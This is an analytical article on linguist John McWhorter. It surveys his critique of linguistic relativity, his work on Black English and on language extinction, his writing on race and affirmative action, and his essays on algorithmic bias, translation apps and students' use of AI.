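Backhaus explains in a chapter-by-chapter review, *The Language Hoax*, that McWhorter compares grammatical features to bubbles that pop up by chance. Some languages make speakers mark how they know something, for example whether they saw it or only heard about it. If a people's outlook produced such markers, peoples with similar outlooks should have them too, but McWhorter finds no such pattern. Hoge (2014), in *The Language Hoax*, gives the example of English, which lost the distinction between familiar "thou"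 and respectful "you" in the 17th century without English society becoming less stratified.

The book's cleverest example is Chinese. Mandarin has no articles, no past tense and often no plural. The Dish's *Language Doesn't Make The Man* (2014) quotes McWhorter's word-for-word English version of the Mandarin opening of Genesis, "Start-start God achieve-make sky-earth." If having two words for blue means that Russians see more blue, he asks, do the Chinese see less of everything? Alfred Bloom came close to saying they do in 1981, when he argued that Chinese speakers reason less readily about what might have been because their grammar has no special form for it, and other researchers criticized him severely.

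This argument shows that people are inconsistent if they like the hypothesis only when it flatters someone, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. A consistent defender could accept that Mandarin makes some tasks slightly harder and others slightly easier, and then measure the differences.

The best-known measurement involves Russian, which has no general word for blue; light blue is *goluboy* and dark blue is *siniy*. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues showed people one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower two matched it (*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, 2007). When the shades were similar, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds on average if the two lower squares were on opposite sides of the *goluboy*–*siniy* boundary and 1,288 if they were on the same side.

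That is an advantage of 124 milliseconds, or about a tenth of the response time. It disappeared when the shades were further apart. It also disappeared when people had to silently rehearse a string of digits, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern, which suggests that they were using the words. English speakers showed no advantage.

McWhorter calls the experiment "top-class" but says that a delay of an eighth of a second is not a different way of seeing the world. Backhaus thinks he is too quick to laugh at it, since psychologists learn a great deal from small differences in timing. Both can be right, because a short delay can be good evidence that words affect perception even if it makes no difference to anyone's life.

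The effect may not exist. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task with more trials per color pair and found no speed advantage at the boundary in either of two experiments. They suspect that the 2007 result came from the darker blues, which take longer to tell apart, and from a Russian group that was slow overall. Their repetition was not exact, because their screen could show only 15 of the original 20 shades. Russian speakers did switch from one name to the other somewhat more sharply than English speakers switched from "dark blue" to "light blue."

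Defenders can point to a much larger effect in the case of space, one that shows up in people's answers rather than their reaction times. Speakers of Tzeltal, in Mexico, and Guugu Yimithirr, in Australia, say "north of your foot" where English speakers would say "in front of" or "to the left of." In one experiment, people looked at objects on a table, walked to another room, faced the opposite way and laid the objects out again. English speakers kept the arrangement the same relative to their own bodies, while Tzeltal speakers kept it the same relative to compass directions.

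The cause of the difference is less clear. McWhorter points to the Tzotzil, who live in the same surroundings as the Tzeltal and speak a language with "left" and "right," yet solve the puzzle by compass. That suggests the land matters more than the language. The linguist Guy Deutscher, whose *Through the Language Glass* McWhorter was answering, points to two African peoples in similar surroundings. Only the one whose language uses compass directions instead of "left" and "right" solves the puzzle by compass. Davis noticed that neither author mentions the other's example.

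Other effects are smaller or less consistent. When children were shown a porcelain lemon juicer, a wooden one and some pieces of porcelain, Japanese children tended to group them by material, while American children grouped them by shape. This fits Japanese grammar, which treats nouns more like names of materials. Spanish speakers found it easier to remember an apple called Patricia than one called Patrick, because the Spanish word for apple is feminine. *Feminine fox, not so feminine box* (2025) found these gender effects fairly reliable for animals but much weaker for objects, where they appeared only when participants were asked about gender openly.

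Newer computer studies don't settle the matter. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) used two language models to compare how 196 basic concepts relate to each other in 81 languages. With one model, the average difference between languages was 0.87 for social and cultural concepts and 0.92 for nature and motion, on a scale from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (no relation). So languages differ a good deal in how their words relate to each other. But the study had no human participants, and McWhorter never denied that languages differ.

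Hoge observes that the dispute depends on what "thought" means. Language affects perception and memory, but there is little evidence that it affects people's ideas and beliefs. McWhorter's position is well supported for ideas and beliefs, but his subtitle, *Why the World Looks the Same in Any Language*, is broader than that. Davis found that McWhorter and Deutscher agree about most of the experiments and differ mainly in what they expect future ones to show.

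### Black English as a system

In one chapter of *The Language Hoax*, McWhorter looks for a worldview in a sentence of Black English: "Dey try to cook it too fast, I'm-a be eatin' some pink meat!" He finds none, and wonders whether people would find one more easily if a farmer in the hills of Vietnam had said it. The sentence could equally illustrate the argument of *Talking Back, Talking Black* (2017) that Black English is a variety with its own rules, not standard English with mistakes.

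The first half has no "if," but the order of the clauses makes it a condition, so the sentence means "if they cook it too fast, the meat will be pink." "I'm-a" marks the future but works only with "I," a limit that someone who was merely careless would have no reason to observe. A speaker can say "he gon' eat" but not "he's-a eat."

Black English also has a rule for the verb "be". "She be working" means that she works regularly, and "she working" means that she is working now. "She be working right now" is therefore a mistake in Black English, although an outsider imitating it might well say it. Standard English has no special verb form for this distinction and uses "she works" for habits and much else.

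This fits McWhorter's general rule that a usage is not an error if enough speakers of the language share it. He thinks people enjoy correcting grammar because it is one of the last respectable ways to look down on others. In an interview printed with Hoge's review, he said that race makes this condescension worse, but that people who point this out tend to forget how much scorn uneducated white speakers get.

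McWhorter's authority on Black English is a little different from his authority on creoles. Interviewers often list Black English among his research interests, but he told Conversations with Tyler that nonstandard grammar is "not actually my academic subject" and joked that he plays such a specialist on television. Many linguists have described the rules of Black English, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on him.

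### How many languages will survive

Because McWhorter doubts Sapir and Whorf's ideas, he can't rely on the usual argument for saving small languages, that each offers a unique view of the world. He argues instead that a people needs its own language to remain a separate culture, however that language is structured.

In 2022 McWhorter told 80,000 Hours that he expected the world's roughly 7,000 languages to fall to 500 or 600 in a century. He blames ordinary choices more than persecution, which he thinks is largely over. In his example, two people from different villages marry and move to a city, where they speak Swahili to each other because neither knows the other's language well. Their children learn Swahili and only bits of their parents' languages. He also retold a story about the phonetician Peter Ladefoged, who met a speaker of Dahalo, a small East African language. The man was pleased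 that his son preferred Swahili and was earning money, and Ladefoged felt in no position to tell him he was wrong.

McWhorter's forecast is among the more pessimistic ones. For the number of languages to fall from 7,000 to 550 in a century, about 65 would have to disappear each year. *The Power of Babel* gave a rate of one every two weeks, which would mean 2,600 lost in a century and more than 4,000 left. The book also cited an estimate that 90% could be gone by about 2100, which is consistent with that rate only if losses speed up sharply. In a study published in December 2021, Lindell Bromham and colleagues modeled the prospects of some 6,500 languages. They expected losses to speed up, but put the total at about 1,500 by the end of the century. That would leave roughly ten times as many languages as McWhorter expects, though his forecast is for some twenty years later.

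He has also become less hopeful about reviving languages. In *The Power of Babel* he used Irish, Māori and Hawaiian to show that people can bring a language back. By 2022 he was saying that revival movements had very rarely produced many children who grew up speaking the language, and that the best anyone can do for a nearly extinct language is probably to record it well.

### Later books, lectures and *Lexicon Valley*

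McWhorter's *Nine Nasty Words* (2021) is about profanity, and *Pronoun Trouble* (2025) tells the history of the English pronouns, including the singular "they" and the "me" in "Billy and me went to the store." *Words on the Move* was his seventeenth book, according to Kirkus Reviews, and Penguin Random House now credits him with twenty-three.

He has also recorded five lecture series for The Great Courses: *The Story of Human Language*, *Understanding Linguistics*, *Myths, Lies, and Half-Truths of Language Usage*, *Language A to Z* and *Language Families of the World*. He said in 2014 that he made them to reach an audience beyond undergraduates at a time when people were reading less. He said most people would rather listen than read, and suspected this was true of more academics than one might think.

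McWhorter took over the podcast *Lexicon Valley* at Slate in 2016, and it moved to Booksmart Studios in 2021. He is no longer the only host. By June 2026 the podcast's feed also listed Mike Vuolo and Bob Garfield as hosts, and McWhorter appeared in three of the eleven episodes released between late February and early June.

His episodes usually start with something small that listeners can hear. In "The Sound of a Car Backshifting," from March 2026, he points them to old films and radio programs, in which speakers put more stress on the end of "automobile" than people do now. As a compound becomes the name of a familiar thing, its stress tends to move toward the front, which is also why a "blackboard" sounds different from a "black board."

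"Open Season for Racists," from February, takes a similar approach to the phrase "openly racist." McWhorter and Vuolo explain it as a retronym, a new name for an old thing that becomes necessary once a different kind exists. Nobody said "analog watch" before there were digital ones, and "openly racist" is only worth saying when "racist" alone no longer implies open racism.

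## Opinion writing on race, politics and artificial intelligence

McWhorter became a commentator on race through an essay on affirmative action at Berkeley. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Pinker recommended him to Edge, a website for scientists and scholars. Its editor proposed interviewing McWhorter about his new book, *Word on the Street*, but McWhorter offered the essay instead.

### The Berkeley essay

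In *The Demise of Affirmative Action at UC Berkeley* (1998), McWhorter called California's ban on considering race in public university admissions crude but "a step in the right direction." Voters had passed the ban as Proposition 209, and Berkeley's admissions of African Americans for the fall of 1998 then fell by 43%. People on campus were angry about this and assumed that McWhorter, as a young black professor, would be just as angry.

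He accepted affirmative action in some cases. In business, he argued, people promote colleagues they know and feel comfortable with, so white managers will tend to promote white people even if they have no racial bias. Universities judge written applications, so familiarity matters less. He also thought Berkeley had been right to lower its standards for black applicants in the 1960s, when most of them were seriously disadvantaged. By the 1990s, he said, the policy mainly helped the middle class.

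His evidence was the family income of the 257 black freshmen who entered in 1997. The parents of 83 made $30,000 a year or less, and those of 174 made at least $40,000, including 107 whose parents made at least $60,000. The first two groups account for all 257 students, leaving none between $30,000 and $40,000, so one of the cut-offs is probably wrong. Even so, about two thirds of the students did not come from poor families.

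McWhorter argued that even middle-class black students had lower test scores because black children of every class tended to regard doing well in school as "white." He thought this attitude came from a justified distrust of white institutions, but that only black people themselves could now end it.

McWhorter argued that the policy also did harm. A black student could not know how far she had earned her place, and her classmates might start to doubt black people's ability in general. He thought white applicants who lost places to the children of black doctors and lawyers had a fair complaint, and he found it insulting to assume that those children could not meet the usual standard.

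McWhorter wanted Berkeley to base admissions preferences on class instead of race, and schools to start regular standardized testing in junior high. By his own figures, a preference for low-income students would have covered only about a third of the black freshmen, so he was accepting a large drop in their number, at least until scores rose.

### *Losing the Race*

The publisher of his linguistics book suggested expanding the essay. McWhorter told Columbia News that he refused at first because he didn't see why anyone would care what a linguist thought about race. The resulting book, *Losing the Race* (2000), became a bestseller. In it, he accuses black Americans of three habits of mind, which he calls cults. Victimology is the habit of treating racism as the main obstacle to success long after it has stopped being one. Separatism leads people to see mainstream culture and its standards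 as not meant for them. Anti-intellectualism is the attitude to school that he had described in the essay.

He based the third charge partly on test results. In *Explaining the Black Education Gap*, he wrote that black students did worse on average than any other major group in the country, at every age and in every social class. A gap that persists among the middle class cannot be due to low income alone, but it could have causes other than culture, such as the quality of schools or how recently a family became middle class. He had allowed for the effect of recent entry to the middle class in the Berkeley essay, where he recalled well-paid black families from his childhood whose attitudes to books were still working-class, but he did not think those families were typical.

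The rest of his evidence came from his own classrooms. He wrote that only black students had ever disappeared from his courses without explanation or done so badly on a test that he wondered how they could have attended class. In *Voice of Dissent*, a 2001 interview, Burdman pointed out that some Berkeley professors disputed this. McWhorter answered that all but one of them taught courses on black subjects, where black students might try harder. He said many white professors agreed with him but would not say so in print. He kept a stack of old exams and went through it every six months "to make sure that I'm not crazy."

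The exams may well have been as bad as McWhorter remembered, but they don't show why. Berkeley was then admitting many black students with lower grades and scores than their classmates, and a group that arrives less prepared will do worse on average, regardless of its members' attitudes toward books. McWhorter told Burdman that the three black students he was working with after the ban were exceptions to his account, partly because they had been admitted for the same reasons as everyone else. If a new admissions rule was enough to change what he saw, the old rule explains at least some of what he had attributed to culture. He could reply that culture causes the poor preparation, but he couldn't learn that from his own students' exams.

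McWhorter candidly called the book "an informed editorial" rather than scholarship, but his factual claim about millions of students needs the same evidence in an editorial as in a journal.

Time's *Are Blacks Biased Against Braininess?* predicted that the book would make him a hero to "the black-bashing crowd." By McWhorter's count, about 400 of the 1,100 letters he received came from black readers, and nearly all of those praised the book. People who write to an author are not a representative sample of readers, but the letters suggest that his audience was not only white. He also told Burdman that he would never again spend 300 pages criticizing black people.

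### *Woke Racism*

McWhorter's best-known later book on race, *Woke Racism* (2021), opposes what he calls third-wave antiracism. In his account, the first wave fought slavery and legal segregation, and the second fought racist attitudes. The third holds that racism runs through every institution and that white people share the guilt simply by living among those institutions. He told The Philadelphia Citizen that he was thinking of people such as the historian Ibram X. Kendi and Robin DiAngelo, who wrote *White Fragility*. He had reviewed DiAngelo's book in 2020, when the George Floyd protests revived its sales, and wrote that it "openly infantilized Black people."

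McWhorter says this movement is literally a religion, and that an anthropologist "would see no difference in type" between it and Pentecostalism. In his account, white privilege is its original sin, which white people have from birth and can confess but never get rid of. Its scriptures are books by DiAngelo, Kendi and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Its believers, whom he calls the Elect, accept contradictions, such as that white people must always try to understand what it is like to be black and that they never can. He concludes that arguing with the Elect is pointless and that other people should help black Americans without them. In a December 2022 talk at American University, he again described modern antiracism as a religion that people accept without question, according to the student newspaper's report, *SPA Political Theory Institute holds discussion to critique anti-racism as practiced today*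 (2022).

Whether McWhorter is right to call third-wave antiracism a religion depends on the definition. It is not one if a religion needs gods or an afterlife. It may qualify if sacred texts, a sense of sin and hostility to doubters are enough, but so would many political movements, and readers would learn much less from the comparison with Pentecostalism.

The advice not to argue is a bigger problem. A reader who accepts it can dismiss any objection from the other side as a statement of faith. McWhorter doesn't follow it himself. He told The Philadelphia Citizen that Kendi reduces every problem black people have to racism, and called this "a fourth grader's analysis of how society works." If that is Kendi's view, it is a theory about causes that people can test against evidence.

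McWhorter proposes three policies:

1. End the war on drugs.
2. Teach reading by phonics, in which children learn to sound out letters, especially to those with few books at home.
3. Offer free vocational education, so that people can do well without a four-year college degree.

These three proposals are more practical than the rest of the book, and none depends on whether antiracism is a religion. Many of the people he calls the Elect would presumably support the first. But none deals directly with discrimination by employers or landlords, the subject critics think he gets wrong.

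In *Dear John*, an Indianapolis Recorder columnist complains that McWhorter often plays down how much racism limits black people's opportunities, and finds it hypocritical that he also suggests racism keeps them from getting credit for what they achieve. In 2001, McWhorter had told Burdman about a similar experience. A colleague in his department had repeatedly heard him speak French and read a résumé that included a paper in French, yet still assumed he didn't know the language. McWhorter would not call this racism, but described it as a "tiny burden" and much better than what he would have faced fifty years earlier.

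The two positions are compatible, because a person can succeed without getting full credit. They are harder to reconcile if the people who withhold the credit also make the decisions. A professor who can't take in that a black colleague speaks French may also underrate a black job applicant, who would never find out.

### The New York Times column and his politics

In his New York Times column, McWhorter writes about race, language, music and education, often in the same piece. In 2021 he wrote about the dispute over critical race theory, a body of legal scholarship on how institutions sustain racial inequality. He agreed that schools were not, strictly speaking, teaching it to children, but thought parents might still have good reason to object to lessons that drew on it.

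He returned to affirmative action in the summer of 2023, using his own career as the example. *On Race and Academia*, published by FAIR, an advocacy group he advises, quotes his memory of looking for his first permanent academic job. He came to believe that his skin color was "the main reason for my hire" and that his work at the time did not justify a top post. Why Evolution Is True quotes his complaint that people find it "somehow ungracious to expect as much of Black students" as of others. His story illustrates the self-doubt he had warned about in 1998. It also supports the case for affirmative action, because a university took a chance on him and got a productive scholar.

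McWhorter has described himself as "a cranky liberal Democrat." He backed Ralph Nader, who ran to the left of the Democrats, for president in 1996 and 2000, and later supported Barack Obama. In 2001 he told Burdman that he was a centrist, that everything about the Bush administration appalled him except its approach to race, and that "black conservative" only meant a black person who opposed racial preferences. In June 2023 he gave qualified support to reparations, particularly for the descendants of people denied bank loans because of where they lived. Few conservatives would do the same. His job at the Manhattan Institute probably did as much as his opinions to get him labeled a "black conservative."

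His tone has softened on some subjects. In 2003 he blamed hip-hop for promoting violence, misogyny and lawlessness among young black people, and singled out Tupac Shakur, Jay-Z and others. In 2023 he wrote that hip-hop had become a form of American poetry. The two views are compatible, since good poetry can have bad effects, but he had gone from treating the music as a social problem to treating it as an art.

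His belief that America has made progress on race has changed much less. After Obama's reelection, he told Columbia News that racism had declined but not died, and that the fair comparison was with 1982, not 1912. He extended the argument to the whole country in a lecture at Cornell on November 2, 2026, part of a series for America's 250th anniversary. According to *At Cornell, McWhorter argues America's progress outweighs failures*, he rejected the idea that the United States is a failed experiment. He said pessimists tend to blame white or wealthy people for complicated problems, to act as if remaining inequality cancels out progress, and to overlook the good in modern life, such as its inventions and arts.

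He cited *American Quarterly*, a journal of American studies, as an example. A Progressive Policy Institute analysis had classified 80% of the journal's work from 2022 to 2024 as critical of the United States, 20% as neutral and none as positive. The absence of positive work is striking, but scholars often choose a subject because something is wrong with it, so the figures would be more informative alongside the same count for another field or for the 1990s, which he contrasted with the present.

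McWhorter criticized both the left and the right. He objected to the rhetoric and procedures of the Democratic Socialists of America and to the MAGA movement's idealized picture of an earlier America. He thought that conditions could improve after Donald Trump leaves office and that a later government might reverse the cuts to health care.

### Can software be racist?

McWhorter writes about artificial intelligence mainly as a linguist and a teacher. General searches found no statement by him on AI risk or regulation.

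In his first piece on artificial intelligence, a 2016 essay for Time, McWhorter argued that an algorithm cannot be racist, because racism requires intention and software has none. He wrote that unless the engineers wanted a product to discriminate, its bias is a bug that they should fix like any other. A practical advantage of this view is that engineers may admit a fault more readily if nobody is calling them racists.

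Software can do what its designers asked and still be biased in ways nobody intended. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It accurately predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost. But because the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

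Predicting cost was arguably still a mistake, and the researchers showed that predicting health instead would greatly reduce the bias. But the designers were unlikely to notice the mistake while the predictions were accurate. The researchers found it by comparing black and white patients. Intention is a sensible test of whom to blame, but a company that looked only for bad intentions or malfunctions would have missed this problem.

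McWhorter's premise also conflicts with his view of language. He holds that a usage is not an error once enough speakers share it, and many people now call an unequal result racist without implying that anyone intended it. He can argue that this wider meaning causes confusion or needless offense, but by his own rule he can't call it an error.

### Translation apps

In a July 25, 2023, column, McWhorter argued that translation apps would remove most of the practical need to learn foreign languages but would not make learning them obsolete. MultiLingual's *How AI is changing the way we study languages* quotes his example of old textbook dialogues in which a traveler reserves a hotel room or orders a meal, tasks a phone can now do for the traveler.

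McWhorter told Columbia News in 2013 that he hoped to spend the next part of his life devising better ways to teach people to speak a language quickly. But because he doubts that language shapes thought, he can't recommend learning French or Mandarin as a new way of seeing the world. That leaves pleasure, curiosity and the wish to know other people as reasons to learn a language, and these matter much more to some learners than to others.

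The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, writing in The Atlantic that summer, was much more troubled by translation software because he valued the effort itself. Language Hat's *AI and Language Learning* discusses his account of working hard to give a halting speech in Mandarin, and his question of who would boast of reaching the top of Everest by helicopter. Language Hat was unimpressed and compared him to an old man who recalls walking six miles to school through the snow, uphill both ways. Language Hat preferred a prediction that some people will go on learning languages for the challenge and the culture, while the rest will regard those learners much as people now regard endurance athletes.

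McWhorter could accept that prediction easily, while Hofstadter would see it as a loss. They differ mainly over people who would learn a language only if they had to. Hofstadter's comparison with climbers fits people who want to learn a language, but most people who need a hotel room only want the room. But some students who start a language because it is useful or compulsory come to love it, and fewer people will do so if the practical reason disappears.

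The same technology takes away some people's reason to start learning a language, but it also makes learning easier for those who already want to. MultiLingual points out that chatbots are available at any hour and can correct and explain a learner's mistakes and switch between Mexican and Argentinian Spanish.

### Students, essays and slop

McWhorter took a similar line on schoolwork in "My Students Use AI. So What?", an essay for The Atlantic in October 2025. He accepted that young people read less and that his students used AI to read for them and write their papers, but this did not greatly worry him. He asked who could blame them for giving AI work that they would probably give it anyway once they had jobs. He had earlier welcomed phones in class, telling Columbia News in 2013 that teaching was more fun when students could look up whatever he said.

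McWhorter also defended what young people watch in an essay. He limits his daughters' "digital junk," but thinks they are wittier than he was at their age because of the comic language they hear online. According to *Kids prefer memes and make-up videos to 'War and Peace'* (Jacobs, 2025), McWhorter expects print to survive and sees the growth of newsletters and podcasts as a sign that people want more ideas. Jacobs thought McWhorter was deceiving himself.

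Frederick Hess, an editor at the journal Education Next who usually admires McWhorter, called the essay "glibly unserious." In *Of AI and Our Desire to Believe the Kids are Alright*, he compared McWhorter to the many parents who give their child's school an A or a B however bad it is. He also recalled the experts who, a decade or more earlier, had promised that smartphones would transform teaching. He mainly argued that students write essays to learn to think, and that they should learn to write without AI before they write with it, just as a child can use a calculator once she knows arithmetic.

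The two men disagree less about classroom practice than the titles of their pieces suggest. McWhorter wrote that teaching students to write an essay "is still necessary" and recommended handwritten exams, harder questions and more credit for class participation. Hess agreed with these measures but called them halfhearted coming from someone who had just excused the students.

Hess is right that what students will do at work is a poor excuse for skipping an exercise meant as practice, though it is a reason not to grade them on a skill they will never need. He is less convincing about the harm, because he relies on comparisons with phones, cars and power saws and cites no study of students who wrote with AI. Schools could test for this harm by having students write without help at the end of a year and comparing those who had used AI with those who had not.

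McWhorter was less relaxed when AI reused his own work. In early 2026 he made an opinion video for the Times about "slop," low-effort material that AI produces in bulk. He had recorded a *Lexicon Valley* episode on the Ukrainian language after Russia's invasion, and later found that an AI had turned it into "one of the most peculiar articles I've ever read." According to Briefly's *When the Internet Cooks, It Serves Slop*, he argued that slop had reduced AI from a powerful mystery to an everyday and sometimes dangerous nuisance. His description may match what people see of AI on the internet, but it is a poor guide to what the technology can do.

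The word "slop" was a natural subject for McWhorter. The American Dialect Society had just made it the word of the year for 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reported that "AI slop" had lost the previous year's vote, and that "slop" won once people no longer needed to put "AI" in front of it.

His disgust at the Ukrainian article is hard to reconcile with his calm about student papers, since a paper a chatbot writes from other people's work is much the same kind of text. He could answer that the article misled readers who wanted to learn about Ukrainian, while only the teacher reads a class paper. But the teacher has to judge from that paper what the student can do.
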